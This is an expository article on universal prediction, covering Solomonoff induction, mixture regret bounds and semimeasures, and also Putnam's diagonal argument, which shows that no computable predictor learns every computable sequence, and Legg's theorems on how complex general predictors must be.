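# What universal prediction loses when its hypotheses are limited in computing time

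## What does universal prediction promise when computation is free?

Universal prediction, a topic in learning theory and the philosophy of induction, seeks a single rule that predicts the next item of a sequence well, whatever process produces the sequence. The best-known such rule is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It takes every computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the data, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and shifts weight towards the programs that have predicted well so far. Given unlimited computation, it learns every pattern that a program can generate. But no computer can carry out the method, and a predictor in actual use must also answer within a time limit. Judging what a time-limited substitute loses requires an exact statement of the original guarantee.

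It is surprising that any guarantee exists, because counting the possible strings gives no reason to expect one bit over the other. Suppose a predictor has seen the first ten bits of a twenty-bit string. Of the 1,024 strings that begin with those bits, 512 continue with 0 and 512 with 1. Someone who treats all strings as equally likely therefore learns nothing about the next bit from the first ten, and a rule that beats chance on some strings must do worse than chance on others. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use a "no free lunch" argument of this kind to show that every learner starts with a bias that does not come from the data. Solomonoff's method is biased towards sequences that short programs print.

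### Bits, losses and regret

Here, a predictor is a rule that takes the bits seen so far and returns a guess at the next bit, or a probability for it. The environment is the process that generates the bits, and it may be deterministic, like a program that prints the binary digits of π, or random, like a biased coin. An infinite sequence is computable if some program prints it one bit after another. Working with bits loses little generality, since one can encode most other data and learning problems as bits.

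There are two ways to score a predictor, and the cruder is to count its errors. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, defines *learning to predict* a sequence as making only finitely many errors on it. The last error can come arbitrarily late, and an observer may never know that it has passed. For predictors that give probabilities, Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, counts expected errors, so a predictor that gives the wrong bit probability 0.3 adds 0.3 to its total.

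The finer score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A prediction of 1/2 has a loss of exactly 1 bit whatever happens. A prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits if it is right and 3.3 bits if it is wrong. If the predictor gave probability zero to what happened, its loss is infinite.

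The probability P(x) that a predictor P gives to a whole string x is the product of the probabilities it gives to each bit in turn. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total log loss on x is −log P(x). When a predictor favours the wrong bit, it gives the right one a probability of at most 1/2 and so incurs a log loss of at least 1 bit. Its total log loss in bits is therefore at least its number of errors.

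Regret is a predictor's total loss minus that of a named competitor on the same sequence, so it is negative when the predictor does better. Every predictor loses a lot on a sequence of fair coin tosses, and regret separates this unavoidable loss from the loss a better method could have avoided.

### Mixtures and dominance

Suppose several hypotheses P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on are available, perhaps infinitely many, and nobody knows which to trust. Give each a positive weight w(i), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The Bayesian mixture ξ is the weighted average

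ξ(x) = w(1)P₁(x) + w(2)P₂(x) + w(3)P₃(x) + …

and it predicts by division: after the string x, the probability of a 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). This amounts to averaging the hypotheses' predictions while updating their weights by Bayes' rule. After each bit, one multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that bit, and then rescales so that the weights add up to 1.

No term in the sum is negative. Dropping all but one of them gives the dominance inequality,

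ξ(x) ≥ w(i)Pᵢ(x) for every string x and every hypothesis i,

and from it the central bound follows in two lines, as Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out:

regret of ξ against Pᵢ on x = −log ξ(x) + log Pᵢ(x) = log [Pᵢ(x)/ξ(x)]

≤ log [Pᵢ(x)/(w(i)Pᵢ(x))] = −log w(i).

The bound does not contain the length of x and requires no assumption about where x came from, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the bits.

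For example, a predictor might start with weight 1/2 on the hypothesis "always 1", 1/4 on "1 and 0 alternating, starting with 1", and 1/4 on "fair coin", and then receive the string 101010.

| Bit that came | Mixture's probability for it | Log loss (bits) | Weight of "always 1" | Weight of "alternating" | Weight of "fair coin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/8 | 0.193 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| 0 | 5/14 | 1.485 | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
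| 1 | 9/10 | 0.152 | 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| 0 | 17/18 | 0.082 | 0 | 16/17 | 1/17 |
| 1 | 33/34 | 0.043 | 0 | 32/33 | 1/33 |
| 0 | 65/66 | 0.022 | 0 | 64/65 | 1/65 |

The mixture makes one error, on the second bit, when most of its weight is still on "always 1". Its total loss is about 1.98 bits. The alternating hypothesis has no loss, so the mixture's regret against it is also about 1.98 bits, just under the bound of −log(1/4) = 2. As the alternation continues, the total approaches 2 bits but never exceeds it.

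If the string is 110010 instead, the second bit eliminates "alternating" and the third eliminates "always 1". Only the coin remains, so ξ(110010) is 1/4 × 1/64, and the mixture loses 8 bits where the coin loses 6. The regret is exactly 2 bits because the mixture gave the coin a weight of only 1/4, having also given weight to patterns that this string doesn't follow.

### Every program as a hypothesis

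The derivation works for more than three hypotheses. Solomonoff included every computable hypothesis, which leaves the question of how to distribute the weights among them.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A typical string of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that produces it is much shorter than a list of the tosses. For a random environment μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities.

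Someone who tosses a coin for each bit has a 2^(−K) chance of typing a particular K-bit program. In a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another, the same tosses can't produce two different programs, so these chances add up to at most 1 and can serve as weights for hypotheses. A hypothesis with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth.

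The Solomonoff mixture, usually written M, can also be defined by feeding a universal computer coin tosses in place of a program. The computer must print its output one bit at a time and may never erase a bit. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. Hutter (2007) notes in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that this random-program distribution and the explicit mixture with weights 2^(−K) agree up to a constant factor.

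He also finds that other weights could hardly do better. If a short program describes the other weights, their bound for any environment improves on K(μ) by at most a constant of about that program's length.

A sequence's complexity depends on the choice of universal computer. Switching computers changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program with which the new computer imitates the old one, but that amount can be large. Sterkenburg stresses that someone who picks the computer after seeing a sequence can give that sequence any complexity. "Short program" therefore has a definite meaning only once the computer is fixed, and the bounds below all depend on that choice.

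### The guarantee

Suppose an n-bit program prints a computable sequence. That program alone contributes at least 2^(−n) to M(x) for every opening stretch x of the sequence, so M's total log loss on the sequence is at most n bits. Each error adds at least 1 bit to this loss, so M makes at most n errors. For example, if a 1,000-bit program prints the digits of π, M makes at most 1,000 errors over the infinite sequence of digits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser bound on errors, about 1.4 times the program's length, using a proof that bounds how far each prediction falls short of certainty.

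In a random environment nobody can avoid errors, so the yardstick changes. One compares the probability that M gives to the next bit with the probability that the environment μ really gives it, squares the gap, averages over the sequences that μ might produce, and adds up over all steps for ever. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, looks back on the theorem he had published in 1978, which puts a finite ceiling on this sum. In the form that Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give, the ceiling is

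½ K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.35 times K(μ).

Li and Teng (2026) state in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that the total error is of order K(μ) in every computable environment μ, however long the sequence. They add up the squared gaps for both possible bits, which doubles the constant.

The proof uses dominance again. The regret of M against μ is at most K(μ) bits on every sequence, up to a constant, so its average over the sequences that μ produces has the same bound. That average is a sum of expected regrets, one per step. Each expected regret, measured with natural logarithms, is at least twice the expected squared gap between the two probabilities, by a standard inequality. The expected squared gaps therefore sum to at most half the total expected regret, which gives the theorem.

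For an environment with a 100-bit description, the squared gaps add up to at most about 35. A gap of 0.1 contributes 0.01, so M is off by 0.1 or more at no more than about 3,500 steps on average, out of infinitely many. M can also learn the predictable part of a sequence that is partly random. Vitányi and Li give the example of a decimal sequence in which digits of π alternate with random digits. M's probabilities tend to 1/10 for each digit at the random places, and M becomes practically certain of the correct digit of π at the others.

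The theorem bounds the total error but not when the errors occur. Hutter shows that after n ones in a row, the probability that M gives to a 0 is roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is tiny for most n but jumps when n has a short description. M therefore gives a 0 a higher probability after 2^20 ones than after a number of ones that is about as large but has no short description. The jumps cannot be many or large, since their sum is finite. Still, for someone who has seen exactly n bits, the theorem guarantees very little about the next one.

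### Programs that fall silent

The mixture falls short of being an ordinary probability distribution because some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. For example, suppose the coin tosses pick one of three programs: with probability 1/2, one that prints 101010…; with probability 1/4, one that prints 111…; and with probability 1/4, one that prints a single 1 and then nothing more. Every output begins with 1, so M(1) = 1. But M(10) = 1/2 and M(11) = 1/4, which add up to only 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is the probability of picking the program that stops printing after its first bit.

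A semimeasure is a function that assigns probabilities to strings, where the probabilities of a string's two continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string itself. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the sequence ends. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* compares it to the possibility that the universe stops at any moment. Sterkenburg doubts that this interpretation is useful, because one could encode the end of the data in the bits like everything else. He sees semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity.

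The silent programs can't be excluded because no procedure can identify them all. Turing showed that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever finish, and the same reasoning applies to whether it will ever print another bit. Nor can any procedure list exactly the programs that print forever. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, therefore enlarged the class of hypotheses around 1970 to include the semimeasures. A procedure can list this larger class, and the mixture over it is itself a member.

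One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−length) to a running total for each program once it has printed x. The total only rises, and it converges to M(x). No one knows at any point how far it still has to rise, since a short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may yet print x.

A prediction, however, is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), so its estimates can both rise and fall before they settle. Say the running totals after some time are 0.008 for x1 and 0.010 for x, which gives a prediction of 0.8. Then a slow program prints x0 and adds 0.010 to the total for x only, and the prediction drops to 0.4. Later another slow program prints x1 and adds 0.020 to both totals, and the prediction rises to 0.7.

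Quantities of this kind are limit-computable, meaning that some program produces estimates that converge to the right value, but without indicating when they are close. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. They proved that M's predictions are limit-computable and that one cannot in general approximate them from below.

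Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no computation can produce rising lower bounds that converge to M's predictions. If such bounds existed, one could write ones until the lower bound on the probability of another 1 passed 1/2, then write a 0 and start again. Each round would finish, because a string that ends in ones forever is computable, so M's probability for another 1 must eventually pass 1/2. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would give the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often, which contradicts its guarantee. The proof does not work for estimates that can also fall, because an estimate above 1/2 may later drop below it.

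Repairing the missing probability does not make the mixture easier to compute. Solomonoff rescaled the probabilities of the two continuations at each step so that they sum to 1, which turns the 1/2 and 1/4 of the miniature example into 2/3 and 1/3. Leike and Hutter show that the rescaled mixture predicts just as well, but now even the probabilities of whole strings are only limit-computable. If one instead removes the contribution of all programs that eventually stop producing output, the result is not even limit-computable for some universal computers.

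### Reliable, or as good as any rival

"Universal" has two meanings in this literature, and they come apart as soon as computation is limited.

One promise is universal reliability, which means that the predictor converges to the true probabilities, with probability 1, in every computable environment. M has this property, by the theorems above. The guarantee depends on the assumption that a computable process generates the data. Many people find this assumption harmless, but it is hard to test. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature may not be under the computability restrictions that bind statisticians.

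The other guarantee is optimality, which holds in any environment but only relative to the computable predictors, on the ground that nobody could use any other kind. A universally optimal predictor's log-loss regret against each computable predictor stays below a constant that holds for every sequence. This also follows from dominance. If we treat Pᵢ as a competing predictor rather than a theory of the data, −log w(i) is the most extra log loss we can incur by following the mixture instead of Pᵢ.

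A mixture can be optimal in this sense and still predict badly. On coin tosses, the best rivals lose 1 bit per toss, and in the long run the mixture does too. Optimality also doesn't guarantee that the mixture's predictions converge whenever some rival's do. If the rival's losses shrink towards zero so slowly that their total still grows without limit, a mixture can match that total while occasionally suffering a large loss on a single prediction.

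The constants in these bounds can also be too large to be useful. A rival whose program contains the next 1,000 tosses of a fair coin will beat M by about 1,000 bits, and the bound allows for this because such a program is at least about 1,000 bits long. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that this is the only way to do much better than M, since a rival's advantage is at most the information about the data already present in its code, plus a constant. This is reassuring about rivals that have the data built in, but less so about a rival with an ordinary program of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. On any sequence shorter than that, a bound of 8 million bits is weaker than the guarantee from predicting 1/2 every time.

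The two meanings also place different demands on the predictor. If only reliability matters, the predictor can be uncomputable to any degree. Sterkenburg argues that semimeasures then bring no benefit, and that a mixture over the computable probability distributions is simpler and gives proper probabilities. Optimality is harder to defend. It compares M with the computable predictors because those are the methods people can use, and by that standard M is not a method. To issue a forecast from M, someone has to decide when to stop improving the estimate. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, and no computable predictor is universal in either sense.

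## Why can no computable predictor learn every computable sequence?

A computable predictor is a program that takes any string of bits and, after finitely many steps, returns a guess at the next bit. For any such predictor, we can build an infinite sequence on which every guess is wrong. We start with the empty string and repeatedly run the predictor on the bits written so far, each time adding the opposite of its guess as the next bit.

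The resulting sequence is the predictor's diagonal sequence, and the predictor gets every bit of it wrong. The sequence is still computable, because a program can print it using the predictor's code and a short loop that flips each prediction. The loop always produces a next bit, since the predictor gives an answer for every string. Legg proves this for predictors with unlimited time, memory and data, so a faster computer or more data would not help.

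A computable predictor is not reliable, because it never converges to the truth on its diagonal sequence, which is also computable. Nor is it optimal, because a rival with the loop that generates the sequence built in predicts it without error.

Each computable sequence can be predicted correctly by a program that ignores the data and prints the sequence. Leshem also proves the converse, that a sequence is computable if some computable predictor makes only finitely many errors on it. A program can compute such a sequence by storing the bits up to the last error and using the predictor's guesses for the rest. The sequences learned by at least one computable predictor are therefore exactly the computable ones, but no single computable predictor learns them all.

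### Laplace's rule and its repairs

Laplace's rule is a simple way to estimate the bias of a coin. After n bits, k of which were ones, it assigns probability (k+1)/(n+2) to the next bit being 1. A predictor using this rule guesses the more probable bit, or 1 if the two are equally probable.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Guess | Diagonal bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
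| 01 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal sequence is 010101…, and Laplace's rule guesses every bit wrong. The rule also does poorly when scored on its probabilities instead of its guesses. Its log loss over the first 100 bits is about 103 bits, slightly worse than the 100 bits of a predictor that always gives 1/2. A trivial rule, "start with 0, then guess the opposite of the last bit", makes no errors.

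That rule also has a diagonal sequence, 111111…, which Laplace's rule predicts perfectly. A third predictor could combine the two by following whichever has made fewer errors so far, and Laplace's rule when they are tied. Running the loop on this combination gives 00111000111000…, with blocks of three from the third bit on. The combination gets every bit wrong, though the pattern is again easy to continue. One can add a rule for blocks of three, but the enlarged predictor is still a program, so it has another diagonal sequence.

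### Probabilities instead of guesses

Leshem shows that the result also holds for predictors that output probabilities, even though a forecast of 0.6 is never simply wrong. The construction needs one adjustment, because a program that computes a probability digit by digit can't always tell whether the probability is exactly 1/2 or slightly more or less. The adjusted construction therefore computes an approximation within 1/6 of q, the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1. If the approximation is at least 1/2, the next bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1.

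If the bit is 0, q is greater than 1/3, and if the bit is 1, 1 − q is greater than 1/3. The predictor therefore gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/3 at every step, so its expected number of errors after N steps is at least N/3. The sequence is computable, and a predictor that reruns the construction makes no errors.

Tightening the approximation's tolerance from 1/6 to 0.01 raises the lower bound on expected loss to 0.49N. A predictor that always gives 1/2 has an expected loss of N/2 on every sequence, so the construction can produce, for any computable predictor, a sequence on which the predictor does at most slightly better than coin tossing. This also holds for predictors that choose their guesses at random, because the construction uses only the probabilities of the guesses.

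With the tolerance of 1/6, the predictor's log loss is at least 0.58 bits per step, so its regret against the perfect predictor grows without limit. The Solomonoff mixture's regret against the perfect predictor never exceeds the length of a program for the sequence.

This also explains why a mixture over all computable predictors is not computable. If a program could list all the predictors that answer every string, and only those, the mixture over the list would be computable, and by dominance it would converge on every computable sequence. No computable predictor does that, so no program can produce such a list.

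### From inductive logic to weather forecasts

The philosopher Hilary Putnam put forward the diagonal argument in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. Carnap wanted a formula for how strongly given evidence confirms a given hypothesis. Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam set two conditions for such a formula. If the data follow a computable pattern, the formula must, from some point on, give each next instance of the pattern a probability above 1/2. It must also be possible to compute a number of further instances that would be enough to bring the probability above 1/2. Putnam proved that no formula meets both conditions, and in a radio lecture the same year he presented the proof as an argument against any "cleverest possible" learning machine.

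In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied learners that see more and more data and must eventually settle on a program that produces it, though they need not know when they have settled. He called this identification in the limit. Jānis Bārzdiņš (often spelled Barzdin) applied the idea to predicting the next item, and in 1972 found exactly what a computable predictor can learn. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* gives a short proof.

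A computable predictor can extend any finite string forever by appending its own guesses. Doing this for every string gives a list of sequences, and one program can compute any bit of any sequence on the list. The list includes every sequence the predictor learns, because after the last error its guesses match the sequence. If the list is written as a table with one sequence per row, flipping the bits along the diagonal, which gives the diagonal argument its name, produces a computable sequence whose k-th bit differs from the k-th bit of row k. This sequence is not in the table, so the predictor does not learn it.

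The converse also holds. If one program can compute all the sequences on a list, some computable predictor learns every one of them, essentially by predicting from the first sequence on the list that fits the data. Lenore and Manuel Blum later characterised the learnable classes by the computing resources their sequences require, with a single bound covering all the sequences in a class. So even a predictor with no time limit learns only sequences that can all be computed within some common limit.

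Statisticians met this problem in 1985 while debating weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. Philip Dawid had proved that a Bayesian forecaster must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no forecaster is calibrated in every possible world. In Oakes's counterexample, the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. After a forecast of 80%, for instance, the chance of rain is 20%.

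Dawid's reply, *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference*, concluded that induction has no universal algorithm. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* describes a deterministic version of the counterexample, in which the weather is bad exactly when the forecast probability of bad weather is below 1/2. This is the diagonal sequence again, and it prevents even calibration, a much weaker aim than predicting the next bit correctly.

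In another comment, Mark Schervish went further and pointed out that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecaster fails to be calibrated, even if one only sorts the days by whether the forecast was above or below 1/2. None of these sequences can be computable, since a program that prints a sequence can forecast it perfectly. They matter only if nature can produce them, and Schervish remarked that nature need not share the statistician's computational limits.

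The remark came in the discussion of Dawid's (1985) *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*. That paper proved that two sets of forecasts that both pass the calibration test must agree in the long run, and proposed treating the agreed values as objective probabilities. Schervish doubted the goal too. According to a passage quoted in *Difference of calibration and forecast with examples*, a thread on a statistics forum, the purpose of probabilistic induction is to learn what one can from what nature has done, not to eventually determine what nature will do next. Someone who accepts this does not need a universal predictor, so the proof that none exists is not a problem for them.

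### Predictors that may fail to answer

The diagonal loop works only if the predictor always gives an answer. In 1975, Kārlis Podnieks showed how much a predictor gains if it may sometimes run forever without answering.

Suppose all programs are numbered. After seeing n bits, a predictor can run the programs numbered up to log₂ n in parallel until one has reproduced all n bits and printed one more, which becomes its guess. If no program ever does this, the search never ends and the predictor makes no guess. If program 20 prints the sequence, it is included from bit 2^20 (about the millionth) on, and every search after that ends. Each wrong guess eliminates the program that produced it, and only about log₂ n programs enter the search over the first n bits. In the first billion bits, the predictor therefore misses at most about a million guesses and gets at most about 30 wrong, a failure rate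 of at most about 0.1%. The failure rate tends to zero on every computable sequence.

The errors may never stop entirely, because new programs keep entering the search, and some fit the data so far but predict the next bit wrongly. Podnieks had already proved that no program makes only finitely many errors on every computable sequence, even if it is allowed to give no prediction at times. To build a sequence that defeats a candidate predictor, one tries all possible continuations in parallel until the candidate predicts the next bit after one of them. One then appends that continuation, followed by the opposite of the predicted bit, and repeats the process. If the candidate learned every computable sequence, the search would always succeed, so the candidate would err infinitely often on a computable sequence.

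This is a gain over predictors that always answer, but someone waiting for a guess cannot tell a long search from an endless one. Belot shows how to turn such a search into a predictor that always gives a probability. If the search never ends, the forecast is 1/2. If it ends after k steps, the forecast differs from 1/2 by 10^−(k+1), in the direction of the bit found, so a search of six steps gives 0.5000001 or 0.4999999. One can compute the forecast to any precision without knowing whether the search will end. On a computable sequence, nearly all the forecasts fall on the correct side of 1/2, but the expected loss stays close to N/2, as Leshem's theorem requires.

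### Uncomputable predictors have diagonal sequences too

The basic argument does not apply to the Solomonoff mixture M, because no program can compute M's probabilities, so the loop would never get a value exact enough to act on. Sterkenburg interprets Levin's enlargement of the class of hypotheses as an attempt to exploit this. No computable distribution dominates all the others, but M is among the semimeasures that programs can approximate from below, and it dominates all of them. If every such semimeasure counted as a possible method of prediction, M would be a method as good as any other, up to a constant.

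M's forecasts, unlike its probabilities for whole strings, are only limit-computable. Putnam's result already implies that they cannot be approximated from below. His second condition requires less than full computability, and any predictor whose forecasts can be approximated from below meets it. M learns every computable pattern, so it meets the first condition and must fail the second.

Sterkenburg shows that the basic diagonal argument returns if we count all limit-computable predictors as possible methods and look for the best of them. If we had what logicians call an oracle, a device that determines whether any given program will ever halt, we could compute a limit-computable forecast to any precision. We would take the current estimate, write a program that searches for a later estimate more than, say, 0.01 away, and use the oracle to check whether the search will ever end. If it won't,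 the current estimate is within 0.01 of the limit. If it will, we move on to a later estimate and check again. This process finishes because the estimates converge.

With this oracle, the loop can run M, or any other limit-computable predictor, and write down the bit to which that predictor assigns the lower probability, up to a small tolerance. By a standard theorem, anything a program can compute with this oracle is limit-computable. The diagonal sequence is therefore limit-computable, and so is the rival predictor that has this sequence built in and never errs.

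The same thing happens with stronger oracles. Predictors form a larger class if they can use a second oracle, which decides whether programs that use the first one halt, and this step can be repeated without end. At every level, one of the two diagonal arguments applies, with that level's oracle added.

M's guarantee for computable sequences still holds, because M's own diagonal sequence isn't computable. But the search for a natural class of possible methods that includes a best one fails, because widening the class to include a stronger predictor also adds new methods that beat it.

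### Are diagonal sequences contrived?

Putnam gave the example of a row of objects in which exactly those at prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that existing inductive methods can establish such a rule, so a formula that claims to reconstruct those methods must be able to establish it too. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a pattern as a law of nature, and proposed to admit only laws of finite span, in which the next item depends on a fixed number of items just before it.

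Some simple predictors fail even under Carnap's restriction to laws of finite span. The diagonal sequence of Laplace's rule, 010101…, obeys such a law because each bit depends only on the one before. The diagonal sequence of the repaired rule, with its blocks of three, also obeys one, since each bit depends on the last three. Carnap's reply has more force for a predictor that learns every deterministic law of finite span, because that predictor's diagonal sequence obeys no such law.

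Any one computable predictor learns only a small part of the computable sequences, in a sense that Belot explains with a game. Two players build an infinite sequence together, taking turns to append as many bits as they like. The first player wants a given computable predictor to do better than chance on the sequence, and the second wants to prevent this. The second player can always win with a computable strategy, which is to append the opposite of each guess until the predictor's success rate falls below 1/3. If the first player has just opened with a million bits that the predictor got right, slightly more than two million contrary bits are enough. Mathematicians call a set meagre, and treat it as small, if the second player can always keep the sequence out of it in such a game. The computable sequences that the predictor learns are therefore a meagre part of all computable sequences.

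A set that is small in this sense can still have high probability. The sequences in which the share of ones tends to 1/2 also form a meagre set, since the spoiler can keep appending long runs of zeros, but a fair coin produces a sequence in this set with probability 1. Dawid answered Schervish along these lines, arguing that every computable Bayesian forecaster assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which all computable forecasters fail to be calibrated. But that is the forecaster's own probability, and the dispute is over whether it is a sound guide to what nature produces.

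It is reasonable to object that a sequence built to defeat a particular forecaster is contrived, but the objection is a bet about which data will occur. Most data probably do not come from a process that computes the forecaster's prediction and outputs the opposite, unless the process contains a copy of the forecaster or an opponent who can run one. Anyone who makes this bet is assuming something about which computable sequences will occur, and can no longer claim to learn all of them.

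### Is incomputability the price of completeness?

Solomonoff accepted the theorem but did not regard it as an objection. If every complete method of induction must be uncomputable, then being uncomputable can't count against a complete method. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had made the same observation about optimal inductive strategies in 1965.

Putnam had to rebut this answer, because his objection to Carnap's formula would be weak if no method could do what he demanded. He therefore claimed that ordinary scientific method meets the demands that the formula cannot. On his account, scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each point they use the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, scientists will eventually accept it and keep it.

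Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, finds that this claim fails. The rule for choosing among proposals is computable, but it works for every computable pattern only if the stream of proposals contains every computable hypothesis, and no program can generate such a stream. A Bayesian mixture given the same stream would do equally well. To learn every computable pattern, scientific method as Putnam describes it therefore needs people to propose every computable hypothesis, and nobody has shown that they do.

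So Solomonoff was right that the defect is not peculiar to this method, but he still concedes that nobody can follow the complete method. He came to describe it as a "gold standard" for induction systems, an ideal against which to measure the methods in use. Those methods are all computable, so each has its own diagonal sequence, which it cannot learn however much computing time it uses. A complete method has to be uncomputable, but being uncomputable does not count in a method's favour, since plenty of uncomputable predictors learn hardly anything.

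One can also stop requiring a usable method and claim only that M is reliable, which the diagonal argument does not refute. But the claim to universality then rests on the assumption that a computable process generates the data, and Schervish's remark applies to it directly. And once predictors may be uncomputable, there is no reason to stop at M, because a mixture over all limit-computable distributions is reliable in every environment where M is and in many more, including the one that produces M's diagonal sequence.

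## Must a more general predictor be a more complex one?

The diagonal argument shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, but one might still learn every simple sequence, meaning every sequence that some program of at most n bits prints. In 2006, at the conference Algorithmic Learning Theory, Legg presented a set of theorems on how long such a predictor's own program must be. The theorems place no limit on its running time, memory or data.

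Here, a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. The bounds hold up to a constant that depends on the choice of universal computer but not on the predictor, the sequence or n.

### Short predictors for complex sequences

Every computable sequence has a predictor only slightly longer than the shortest program that prints the sequence, because the predictor can ignore the data and run that program.

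A predictor can also be far simpler than the sequences it learns. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million coin tosses and continues with zeros forever. A program for such a sequence must contain the tosses and so needs about a million bits, while the predictor needs hardly any.

The complexity need not all be in the opening stretch, as it is in that example. Suppose a block of a million coin tosses repeats forever. The sequence remains complex however much of its beginning we remove, because the rest still contains the million tosses. A short predictor can try every way of reading the data as an opening stretch followed by a repeating block, starting with the shortest combinations, and guess that the first pattern that fits will continue. After enough repetitions, it makes no more errors.

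A short predictor can learn some sequences of arbitrarily high complexity, but Legg proved that no short predictor can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity.

### The price of learning every simple sequence

Let p be a predictor of complexity K(p). A program for its diagonal sequence, on which every guess is wrong, consists of p and a loop that flips p's guesses. The loop has some fixed length c, so the diagonal sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the diagonal sequence cannot be one of them, so its complexity is greater than n. Putting the two together gives

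K(p) > n − c.

If the loop takes 50 bits, for instance, every predictor of 1,000 bits fails on some sequence of complexity at most 1,050.

A more complex predictor, however, need not be more general. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* makes this point about a similar bound, on programs that try to determine which other programs halt. Adding random bits to such a program raises its complexity but doesn't help it solve new problems. Similarly, a predictor could take its first million guesses from a table of coin tosses and guess 0 from then on. Its complexity would be about a million bits, but it would learn exactly the same sequences as a predictor that always guesses 0. The theorem limits how general a predictor of a given complexity can be, and most predictors are far less general than that limit allows.

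The best predictors do come close. A predictor meant to learn every sequence of complexity up to n could run all programs of up to n bits and guess from one that fits the data, but some programs stop printing, and again no procedure can always tell these from slow ones. Legg's predictor therefore stores a single number, h, the count of programs of up to n bits that print forever. After k bits of data, it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. This always happens eventually, because h of the programs never stop printing. The predictor then guesses the next bit of the first program, in some fixed order, whose output agrees with the data.

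When k is small, the first h programs to print k + 1 bits may include some that later stop. But there are only finitely many programs of up to n bits, so there is a longest output among those that stop. Once k exceeds its length, the h programs that reach k + 1 bits are exactly those that print forever, and one of them prints the true sequence. Every other sequence they print differs from the true one at some point, so after finitely many bits the data have ruled them all out, and the predictor makes no more errors.

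Storing the number of programs that print forever takes much less room than listing which ones do. There are 2,097,151 programs of up to 20 bits, counting the empty one, and the list would need one bit for each. The count needs at most 21 bits, plus about 9 to mark where it ends. A predictor that stores the count needs about n + 2 log₂ n bits. For n = 1,000, the shortest predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n therefore has between 1,000 and 1,021 bits, give or take the constants.

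The theorem also implies that nobody can compress h much, because a short description of h would give a predictor shorter than the theorem allows. If h is too large, the predictor will at some point wait forever for a program that never prints its next bit. If h is too small, the predictor always answers, but it ends each search before the slowest programs have finished and may miss them every time. The wait must be enormous, because if a short program could compute a limit on it, that program could replace h, and the predictor would again be too short.

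A commenter on the essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* describes a closely related method. One stores the first digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, and runs more and more programs until the share that has halted reaches the stored value. The time this takes becomes the time limit for the predictor's hypotheses. On average, each additional digit halves the total probability of the programs that would need longer than this limit to halt.

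Legg concludes that very powerful computable predictors are necessarily complex, and that no elegant theory of prediction can also provide a usable method. These predictors need not take up much storage, though. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, about the length of a long sentence. A single predictor that works for every sequence of complexity up to 8 million bits would fit into about a megabyte, like many ordinary programs. But no one can work out which bits the predictor should contain, and it would take too long to run.

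### Single sequences that no short predictor learns

The theorem concerns predictors that learn a whole class of sequences, so it leaves open whether each sequence in the class has a short predictor of its own. To settle this, Legg defines a second measure of a sequence's complexity, K̇, as the length of the shortest predictor that learns the sequence. K̇ is never more than a constant above the ordinary complexity K, because every sequence has a predictor about as short as the shortest program that generates it. K̇ can also be far below K. For the repeating block of a million tosses, K is about a million and K̇ is a small constant.

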